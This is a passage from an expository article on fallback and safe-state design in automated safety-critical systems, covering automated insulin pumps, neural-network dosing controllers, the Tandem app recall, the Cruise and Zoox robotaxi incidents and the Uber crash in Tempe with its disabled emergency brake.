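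The phone network's monitor relies partly on reports from handsets that an attacker may own, whereas many of an aircraft's sensors are on board and hard to influence from outside. Satellite navigation is an exception, because a transmitter on the ground can imitate its signals. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, a monitor with two trustworthy channels could tolerate one false handset channel, and a monitor with three could tolerate all six. This favours giving an aircraft's monitor its own inertial sensors and radar altimeter, and using satellite navigation only as an additional check.

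Designers can also apply the counting rule to accidental faults, by removing any two sensors and checking whether the rest still determine height and sink rate. They must also allow for common causes such as ice, which can block all of an aircraft's airspeed probes at once.

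## Automated insulin delivery, where stopping can also harm

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and need some at all times, so a pump that stops can harm them. A faulty controller can also harm them by delivering too much insulin.

In an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Many systems still need the user to announce meals. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L).

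*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) identifies overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness within an hour or two. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises and the body burns fat instead, which releases acids into the blood. This condition, ketoacidosis, usually takes several hours to develop and can also kill. Pump users normally take only fast-acting insulin, so they have no long-acting reserve if delivery stops.

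Even fast-acting insulin is slow compared with most control signals. Its effect peaks about 90 minutes after delivery and can last up to eight hours. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, although some designs add a second pump that delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

### A preset rate and a limited suspension

The usual safe state is reduced capability. The pump returns to the basal rate, a background flow of insulin set in advance by the patient and doctor. If glucose is low or falling, the pump suspends delivery for a limited time. The system alerts the patient in either case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume delivery. FDA's *Product Classification* describes the suspension as temporary and based on set thresholds.

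A simple calculation shows why the suspension needs a time limit. Let G be the present glucose level, k the fall in glucose per unit of insulin, E the insulin still active beyond what the body needs, b the basal rate and t the length of the suspension. Glucose then ends up at about

G − k·E + k·b·t

Suppose G is 150 mg/dL, k is 50 mg/dL per unit and b is 1 unit an hour. These figures are illustrative, and people differ widely. If the algorithm has wrongly delivered 4 extra units, a two-hour suspension leads to 150 − 200 + 100 = 50 mg/dL, which is too low. Only food or glucagon can make up the difference. To stay above 70 mg/dL with a two-hour suspension, the overdose must not exceed

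E = (150 − 70) / 50 + 1 × 2 = 3.6 units.

The real limit is lower, because the extra insulin takes effect before withholding insulin helps the patient. Aircraft engineers would say the fallback has less authority than the algorithm, because it can only withhold insulin, which works slowly, while the algorithm can add insulin quickly. Designers therefore have to limit the dose beforehand.

If the suspension was a mistake and E is zero, glucose rises by k·b·t. Such a mistake can happen when someone sleeps on the sensor, because the pressure can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. The formula gives a rise of 25 mg/dL after 30 minutes, 100 mg/dL after two hours and 400 mg/dL after eight hours, by which time ketoacidosis is also a danger. A longer suspension can compensate for a larger overdose, but it does more harm if the trip was spurious.

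The basal rate is not always safe either. If the sensor fails at 150 mg/dL while 2 extra units are active and the patient has not eaten, glucose will fall to 50 mg/dL even if the pump delivers only the basal rate. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from the US company Insulet, allows for this by capping delivery at the preset basal rate when sensor data is missing. According to the regulatory summary at Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, the pump enters this limited mode after 20 minutes without data and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives. The preset rate can also become outdated, because a person's sensitivity to insulin changes over hours to years.

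Systems may use their fallback often, so it has to be good enough for ordinary life as well as for emergencies. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial in which 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days in everyday life. Automation was working 90.2% of the time, which left about 2 hours 20 minutes a day without it.

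### Failures and their triggers

The table combines recommendations from Blauw and colleagues with the reasoning above. Commercial systems differ in the details.

| Failure | Safe state | Trigger | What the trigger may share with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor sends no readings | At most the basal rate | A timer expires after 10 to 20 minutes | The processor |
| The sensor reads too high | At most the basal rate until the patient has checked | A finger-prick test or second sensor disagrees | Nothing, if the test is separate |
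| The sensor reads too low | Suspension with a time limit | A timer ends the suspension | The processor |
| The controller loses its link to the pump | Basal rate stored in the pump | The pump receives no commands for a set time | The pump's battery, if the controller runs on the pump |
| Something blocks the tube | None that the pump can reach: the patient replaces the tube or injects insulin | The pump detects resistance | The pump's electronics |
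| The algorithm orders too much | Smaller dose, then suspension with a time limit | A dose limit; a low glucose reading | The processor; the sensor |
| The algorithm orders too little | Basal rate, with an alert | A high glucose reading | The sensor |

A false high reading is especially dangerous because it affects both the dose and the protection against a wrong dose. If the sensor reads 40% too high, the algorithm gives too much insulin, and a suspension that should start at 70 mg/dL starts only when the true level has fallen to 50 mg/dL. A chemical plant has the same problem when its controller and shutdown system share a pressure sensor.

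A dose limit can block one large overdose even when the sensor is wrong, but several smaller doses that add up to an overdose may each pass. Blauw and colleagues therefore recommend a safety layer that checks every request, and a maximum amount of insulin for each period of time.

A second sensor would help, but they found no agreement on whether patients need one or whether wearing two is practical. *Lower plasma insulin levels during overnight closed-loop in school children*, a hospital trial in Luxembourg, used a second sensor outside the loop only to take independent readings, so it does not show how well one would work as a trigger. If the two sensors disagree, a finger-prick test can provide a third measurement, like the third altimeter on an aircraft.

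Blocked or displaced tubing can make every automatic safe state ineffective, because even a working pump may be unable to get insulin into the body. MLO's *NIH-supported trial shows artificial pancreas improves blood glucose control in young children* reports one case of ketoacidosis, caused by a tubing failure, in the group using the artificial pancreas. A leak is harder to detect than a blockage because the pump meets no resistance, so the system has to infer the leak from glucose that stays high despite repeated doses. Until it does, the algorithm counts the leaked insulin as active, and it may give too little after the patient replaces the tube.

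Blauw and colleagues recommend a second, "safety" processor that immediately stops the pump and warns the patient if the main processor is corrupted. This is presumably because a pump under faulty control could deliver a fatal overdose before a lack of insulin became dangerous. But the patient can tolerate the pump being stopped for only a few hours, so somebody has to respond to the warning.

### A neural network as the controller

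Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested a neural network in place of a conventional dosing algorithm. The conventional algorithm uses model predictive control, predicting glucose with a mathematical model and searching for a suitable dose at each step. The researchers trained the network to reproduce the algorithm's doses, using about 4.5 million simulated days of operation.

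According to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers in sessions at a hotel. Each session lasted 20 hours, and the order was random. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, give the detailed results:

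| Measure | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

With identical inputs, the recommended doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network needs less computing power and could fit into a small pump.

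The trial had no adverse events, but its 15 participants used the network for only 20 hours each, or 300 hours in total. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as one event per 100 hours, or about one every four days. The trial registration, University of Virginia's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, states that the study was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse than the original. The trial also excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis or a severe hypoglycaemic episode with a seizure or loss of consciousness in the previous year.

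The registration specifies a supervised setting, a research platform, a pump and a sensor, but no safety module outside the network. The trial therefore offers no evidence about how well any particular module would contain the network's errors. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the investigators called for external safety supervision because the workings of neural networks are hard to inspect. One suitable design would be a separate module between the network and the pump that could reduce a dose but never increase it. The module would also need its own sensor to protect against false readings.

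The network did not learn during the trial. Kovatchev, in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, says the next step is a network that adapts to each user. Agreement with the original algorithm would then be a weaker safety argument, because the network would be meant to depart from it. The original could still run in the background as a check, as it did in the trial, but this would lose the saving in computing power.

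A later system, AIDANET, uses a much smaller network. In a 2025 trial, six adults used it for a week in everyday life, with remote safety monitoring. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. If the system gives a dose every five minutes, the other 1% is about three doses a day. An average or a percentile doesn't show how large the worst error was, so a separate dose limit is still useful.

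Sometimes the protective layer is itself a neural network. In another trial in the review, a network predicted low glucose and suspended insulin under both controllers being compared, so the comparison cannot show how much protection the network added. A separate system for advising on mealtime doses had safety limits that restricted a median of 5% of its recommendations, or about one every five days at four meal doses a day.

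Rodrigues and colleagues found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026, and several were small pilots. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and most found results comparable to those of existing treatment. This evidence supports further trials but not removing the outer safeguards.

Neither of two recent FDA clearance documents shows that a controller that learns in use has reached patients. FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December, and the published entry does not describe it as AI or machine learning. The algorithm runs on the pod, so losing the phone connection does not disconnect it from the pump. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose technology in February.

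### The Tandem recall

In 2024 a phone app caused some insulin pumps to shut down and stop delivering insulin. The app worked with Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), version 2.7 could crash, after which the iPhone's operating system restarted it. When this happened repeatedly, the extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery early.

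The FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, so there was about one reported injury for every 380 devices. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations, but the company counted only confirmed high blood sugar or events that required medical intervention.

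This was an ordinary software fault, not one caused by AI or a wrong dosing decision. It still shows that shutdown is a poor default for AI-controlled pumps when the patient depends on continued delivery. Unlike a spring-loaded valve in a chemical plant, which moves to a safe position when power fails, a pump without power delivers no insulin.

The app also affected delivery by draining the pump's battery, which required no wrong dosing command. A hazard analysis that covered only the app's commands would have missed this. Blauw and colleagues had already listed the power consumption of wireless communication as a weak point of such systems in 2016. A pump could limit how often it responds to an app and reserve part of its battery for basal insulin.

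The first correction, version 2.7.1, did not solve the problem for everyone. Tandem released another version on 20 August. In the meantime, the company told users to charge the pump before going to sleep, respond to the first low-battery alert and carry backup supplies, all of which depend on the patient.

### The patient as a trigger

A patient who feels shaky, takes a finger-prick test and eats something is acting independently of the sensor and the algorithm. A patient who only reads the glucose value on a phone still depends on the same sensor as the algorithm. If that sensor reads falsely high, the patient may even repeat the algorithm's mistake by taking more insulin.

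Hypoglycaemia can also disable the person who is supposed to respond to it. A confused or unconscious patient cannot eat or stop the pump, much as the F-16 pilot who fainted could not respond to his instructor. Sleep creates a similar problem before glucose is low. The labelling of one cleared controller, reproduced by Innolitics, excludes people who cannot notice alerts or monitor their glucose as recommended, although almost every user is in that position for part of the night.

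Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false or trivial ones, makes patients less reliable still. Suppose glucose becomes dangerously low on one night in 50. An alarm sounds on 95% of those nights, but also on one in ten of the others. Over 1,000 nights, the patient hears 19 real alarms and 98 false ones. If the patient eventually responds to only half of all alarms, the protection fails on

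1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%

of the dangerous nights. An alarm that detected only 85% of dangerous lows but sounded falsely much less often might do better. If the patient responded to 80% of its alarms, the protection would fail on 32% of those nights. These response rates are assumptions, but they show why designers should measure the alarm and the patient together.

Sending the alarm to a partner's or parent's phone avoids relying on a patient who may be asleep or confused. But it adds a phone and usually a network connection to the trigger path, and the alarm still depends on the patient's glucose sensor. Tandem warns that important pump alerts reach the user's phone only when notifications are on and the app is running, so an app that keeps crashing could drain the pump's battery and also fail to pass on the low-battery alert.

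## The Cruise robotaxi whose safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi has no driver to respond to an alarm, so after a failure or a crash the car has to bring itself into a safe state. This usually means stopping, and designers have to decide where. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the woman, who was still underneath it.

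Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines and drew the lessons for safety engineering that both reports had left out. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis and notes that the consultancy is known for working with defendants.

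### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., the pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and fell into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

She landed 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car's software ordered braking only 0.25 seconds before contact, which reduced the speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (30 km/h). According to Exponent, a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

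Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people. He adds that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to respond when she fell back into its path.

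The table gives the events after the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control system responds to a slipping wheel |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
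| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds. It then dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and stopped with a tyre on her leg. Firefighters had to lift the car to free her. She survived, Carrier Management reported.

### The manoeuvre as designed

Cruise's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop, which left the car where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drove to the lane nearest the kerb and stopped there. The second was a minimal-risk manoeuvre, meant to take the car out of moving traffic. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the cars were programmed to drive up to 100 feet (30 m) or one full block while looking for a safe place.

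The choice depended on how severe the software judged the collision to be. The software considered what the car had hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear or side. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, so Exponent concluded that the car's failure to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian did not contribute to the later movement.

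The software's key error was misjudging the woman's position. It worked out which part of the car had made contact from its latest estimates of where nearby objects were, which came largely from lidar sensors that measure distances with laser light. Just before the impact, the woman lay so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side collision, which it ranked as less severe, and chose to pull over.

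A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not classify the location as a permitted stopping place. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still even after misjudging the side of the impact.

Exponent found no fault in the sensors, computers or mechanical parts that could have contributed to the crash. An FMEA might therefore have missed the danger. An analyst using STPA might have found it by asking when the order to pull over would be unsafe, for example when a person is under the car.

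### Triggers that could have kept the car still

Several signals could have told the car to stay where it was, or to stop again once it had moved.

| Possible trigger | What happened | Independence from the perception software |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detector | It registered the contact but assigned it to the side | Partial: it used the software's estimates of where objects were |
| Left side camera | It recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout | None: the same software had to recognise them |
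| Anti-lock brakes | They responded when the wheel ran over her, but the car still pulled over | Separate: they respond to the wheels |
| Traction control | It responded as she resisted the car's motion, but the car continued | Separate: it responds to the wheels |
| Comparison of wheel speeds | It ended the manoeuvre | Separate: it uses wheel sensors |
| Remote staff | They gave instructions only after the final stop | Partial: they judged for themselves, but from the car's cameras |

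The collision detector came closest to being a suitable trigger. It had some hardware of its own, although the published analysis does not identify it, and it correctly registered that the car had hit something. But it chose the response using the same picture of the surroundings that had just proved wrong. The minimal-risk manoeuvre then used that picture too, because the software had no estimate of where the woman was while the car was moving.

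The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise ranked such malfunctions on a scale of five degraded states. In the third state, the car could still pull over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane.

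Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop. Koopman thinks the car was slowing gradually, which fits the three seconds it took to come to rest. The trigger was separate from the perception software, but it was designed to detect a fault in the car. It acted four seconds after the dragging began, and only because the woman's body interfered with a wheel. If she had been lying differently, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

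According to notes from an internal interview, one member of the remote staff in Arizona saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these statements. In any case, the staff had little time. If they connected five seconds after the impact, the car was already moving and would stop 3.8 seconds later. Their video also seems to have been slightly delayed. If the car had waited ten seconds, they would have been connected before it moved.

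### Staying still until a person clears the car

A simpler rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person has checked that it can move safely. The trigger would then need to detect only contact, and would not depend on which side the software assigned the impact to, how the software classified what the car had hit or whether the map was correct.

Koopman argues that a car should not move on its own after hitting something that could be a person. It should stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if the public wants the road cleared quickly. The stop would be latched, as in some aircraft protections, but only a person could release it. The driving software should have no authority to override it.

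Under this rule, the stationary car blocks a lane, another vehicle may run into it, and an ambulance may not get past. Koopman does not quantify these drawbacks. He suspects that Cruise's design was partly a response to criticism of robotaxis that had become stranded and blocked traffic in San Francisco. City officials had also complained about interference with emergency crews.

A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that moving the car would injure somebody under or beside it, and H the harm this would do. Let r be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stationary car, t the time until a person clears it, and h the harm from that second collision. Leaving aside the inconvenience of a blocked lane, waiting is better if

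p·H > r·t·h.

Suppose p is 1 in 100 and a remote operator needs two minutes. If r on a city street is 1 in 2,000, the chance of a second collision during the wait is 1 in 1,000. Waiting is better unless a second collision would do more than ten times the harm of moving the car over somebody. If r on an unlit motorway is 1 in 50, the chance is 4 in 100, and moving may be better. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would depend on traffic and visibility.

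Designers could therefore apply the rule in cities and let cars leave the lane on motorways. But the car would then have to correctly identify what kind of road it was on. If it used a map for this, an error like the one in San Francisco could again cause it to move when it should stay.

The rule is much easier to defend if a remote operator can answer quickly. If clearance on the city street took 15 minutes, the chance of a second collision would rise to about 0.75 in 100, nearly as high as p. Cruise's field staff took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the crash. A car might also mistake a pothole for a collision. If each of 950 cars did so once a month, the fleet would have about 32 false alarms a day. These would block lanes for a total of about an hour a day if each lasted two minutes, but eight hours if each lasted 15.

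Emergency crews may need the car to stay in place or to move out of the way at once, depending on the crash. In San Francisco, firefighters and police used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman. An operator who has to clear the car to move can respond to either request and can also call an ambulance. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had alerted the emergency services. A bystander did so two minutes after the crash.

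Remote clearance is not fully reliable either. An operator relying on the car's cameras may not see underneath it, so the car may have to wait for somebody at the scene. The data link can fail, and many cars may need attention at once. If nobody answers, the car should stay where it is, like the warehouse truck that cannot identify an obstruction.

### The recall of November 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said the car's behaviour raised concerns about how Cruise's vehicles would respond to incidents involving pedestrians. It also accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and, on 2 November, filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

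The recall covered 950 automated driving systems. The report described the defect as a collision detection system that could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that with its new software, the car would have stayed still in the October crash. According to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of NHTSA's recall entry, the company installed the update over the air in its supervised test cars. The driverless cars were to receive it before returning to service.

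The new software corrected the car's response to one kind of collision. The recall report described the defect as pulling over when that was "not the desired post-collision response", which implies that pulling over remained the desired response to other collisions. The change was therefore narrower than a rule that the car must always wait for a person. Its success would depend on how well the software recognised when the car should stay put after a collision. Cruise later left the robotaxi business, as NBC Miami notes.

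### The defence that the crash was too rare

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers discussed whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people under or near them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Other employees called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

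The defence is partly persuasive. No design team can foresee every sequence of events, and this one required a pedestrian crossing against the signal, a driver who did not brake and a fall into the neighbouring lane. The crash caused the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to accidents that others cause, because such accidents are bound to happen. A car with no human supervisor on board will also meet many situations its designers did not expect. Developers should not leave out a scenario because they consider it unreasonable, since leaving it out does nothing to prevent the next similar crash. He thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

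The mileage also looks less reassuring for a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover five million miles in about 53 days, so one pedestrian injury per five million miles would mean about seven a year. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from one injury every five or six years to nearly 40 a year.

Whether a failure mode is credible also depends on how engineers describe it. The woman ended up in front of the car in a highly unusual way, but the hazard, a car moving while somebody is underneath it, could follow from any collision in which a person falls under the car. Staying still would protect that person however the collision began, so designers would not have needed to predict the Nissan's involvement or track the woman through the air.

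### A stable stop with a reassuring name

As Koopman explains, the vehicle-engineering standard SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The standard does not require anyone to show that the risk is as low as possible in the circumstances, and it disclaims any role in safety.

After dragging the woman in San Francisco, the car came to a stable stop with a tyre on her leg. This was not a safe state, because she was still in danger, and it was worse than the first stop seven seconds earlier. Reaching a minimal risk condition therefore does not show that a manoeuvre reduced the risk, and the manoeuvre may even have increased it.

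The term "minimal risk condition" also made the crash harder for others to understand. Two Cruise employees recalled telling the Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition, although the meeting notes do not mention this. Quinn Emanuel comments that officials would not have learned from the phrase that a person was trapped under the car. Cruise used the term again on 19 October in a written answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Cruise wrote that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition by leaving its lane. It did not mention the dragging, but the accompanying video showed it.

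A more neutral name, such as "stopped state", would at least not suggest that somebody had compared the risks. The UN rules of 2026 use a somewhat more neutral term, "mitigated risk condition".

### Zoox's collision response in 2025

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a milder incident in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into one of its empty cars and fell beside it. The car then began to move and stopped again without touching the rider, who had minor injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox paused its driverless operations, changed the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

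NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a Zoox car that was standing still, moving at less than 0.5 m/s or about to set off could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. According to the report, this risk does not arise at higher speeds because the software is very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car is moving, and because a "separate, parallel system" detects impacts and alerts remote staff, who investigate.

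A parallel impact detector is a better trigger than Cruise's if it does not rely on the software's estimates of where people are. But an alert to staff does not alone keep the car still. According to heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the software update improved the tracking of people and was meant to further prevent the car from moving when somebody was close to it, but this still relies on the perception system to find that person. Zoox could add a separate safeguard by letting the impact detector hold the brakes until remote staff release them.

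## Handing control to a driver: the Tempe crash and the UN rules

The Cruise and Zoox cars had nobody on board who could have held the brake. When somebody is behind the wheel, designers can make handover to that person the safe state, but safety then depends on whether that person is ready to drive. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down. The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

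The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

### Detection without recognition

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The table shows how the software interpreted Herzberg as it approached her.

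| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
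| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It then predicted her path from the usual behavior of her current class, with a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane following the lane and an unknown object staying where it was. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to prepare for them.

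A cruder monitor might have done better. Like the warehouse truck's laser scanner, it could have ignored what the object was and detected that it was moving towards the car's lane by extrapolating its sideways motion alone. Such a monitor would also have reacted to many people who were about to stop at the kerb, which is why developers classify objects at all.

### One second without braking

When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it was designed to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, a process Uber called "action suppression". The operator could take over during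 this time, but the car gave no signal that it had begun.

After the second had passed, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

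The suppression was not the only obstacle. From the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 m left when it recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph (19.3 m/s) takes a braking rate of

v²/(2d) = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²,

applied in full from the first instant. The road surface would have allowed about 9 m/s², but the software was limited to 7. At a build-up of 5 m/s³, it would also have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even that, which was longer than it had. Without the suppression but with the same limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph (56 km/h).

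Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, dropped the suppression and let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash. By the same arithmetic, a car with those settings would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph (37 km/h), with roughly a third of the kinetic energy of the actual impact. To avoid the collision, the car would have had to recognise her path earlier. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software did so and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

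### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The car already had Volvo's emergency braking system, sold as City Safety, with its own radar, camera and decision logic. It shared the brakes with Uber's system but was otherwise a largely independent way to trigger braking.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

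These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was designed to respond to pedestrians. The system could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left it travelling at about 15 mph. But a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general conclusion. The same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

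Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, which could presumably have caused false braking. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system to follow if both sent braking commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber could solve them without giving up the protection. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on a priority rule, and City Safety stayed on.

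The NTSB criticized Uber for disabling the car's automatic emergency braking without replacing everything it could do. Uber's system had a better view of its surroundings, with lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but it was weaker at emergency braking, the function that mattered in this crash. It would not brake as hard, or brake just to make an impact milder.

### Why protections that trip too often disappear

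Uber introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This fear was reasonable, because unnecessary hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not blame these collisions on false braking.

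False alarms are also much easier to notice than the benefits of a protection. Suppose an emergency brake activates falsely once in 1,000 miles and is needed once in 100,000 miles. An operator who covers 100 miles a day would experience a false activation every ten working days and a useful one every 1,000, so the brake would startle the operator about 100 times before it first prevented a crash. Anyone who switched it off in the first year would probably notice only an improvement. An F-16 pilot told researchers much the same about automatic recoveries, even though the system was meant to save him.

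Requiring confirmation before the brake acts is a milder way to weaken the brake. If a one-second check removed nine out of ten false alarms, the operator would have ten false activations for each useful one instead of 100. But at 44 mph, the car travels 20 m in that second, nearly all the distance left before the crash in Tempe.

How designers combine two brakes matters as well. Suppose Uber's system and Volvo's each miss one emergency in ten, each brake falsely once in 1,000 miles, and fail independently of each other. If either can brake the car alone, both have to miss before a collision follows:

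0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one emergency in 100.

The price is two false activations in 1,000 miles instead of one. If both have to agree, false activations almost vanish, but the car fails to brake in

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19 emergencies in 100,

which is worse than having either system alone. A rule that lets Uber's software veto Volvo's brake has the same effect. Uber's actual priority rule depends on the circumstances, and the NTSB does not describe it in enough detail to show which of these arrangements it resembles.

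Uber limited its test cars to 25 mph (40 km/h) to reduce false alarms without delaying the brake. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 m, compared with 29 m at 45 mph, so the software can wait for better evidence and still stop in time. Uber shortened the suppression period in steps while watching for side effects, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms at this speed. The drawback was slower and less varied testing, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

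### The operator as the last safeguard

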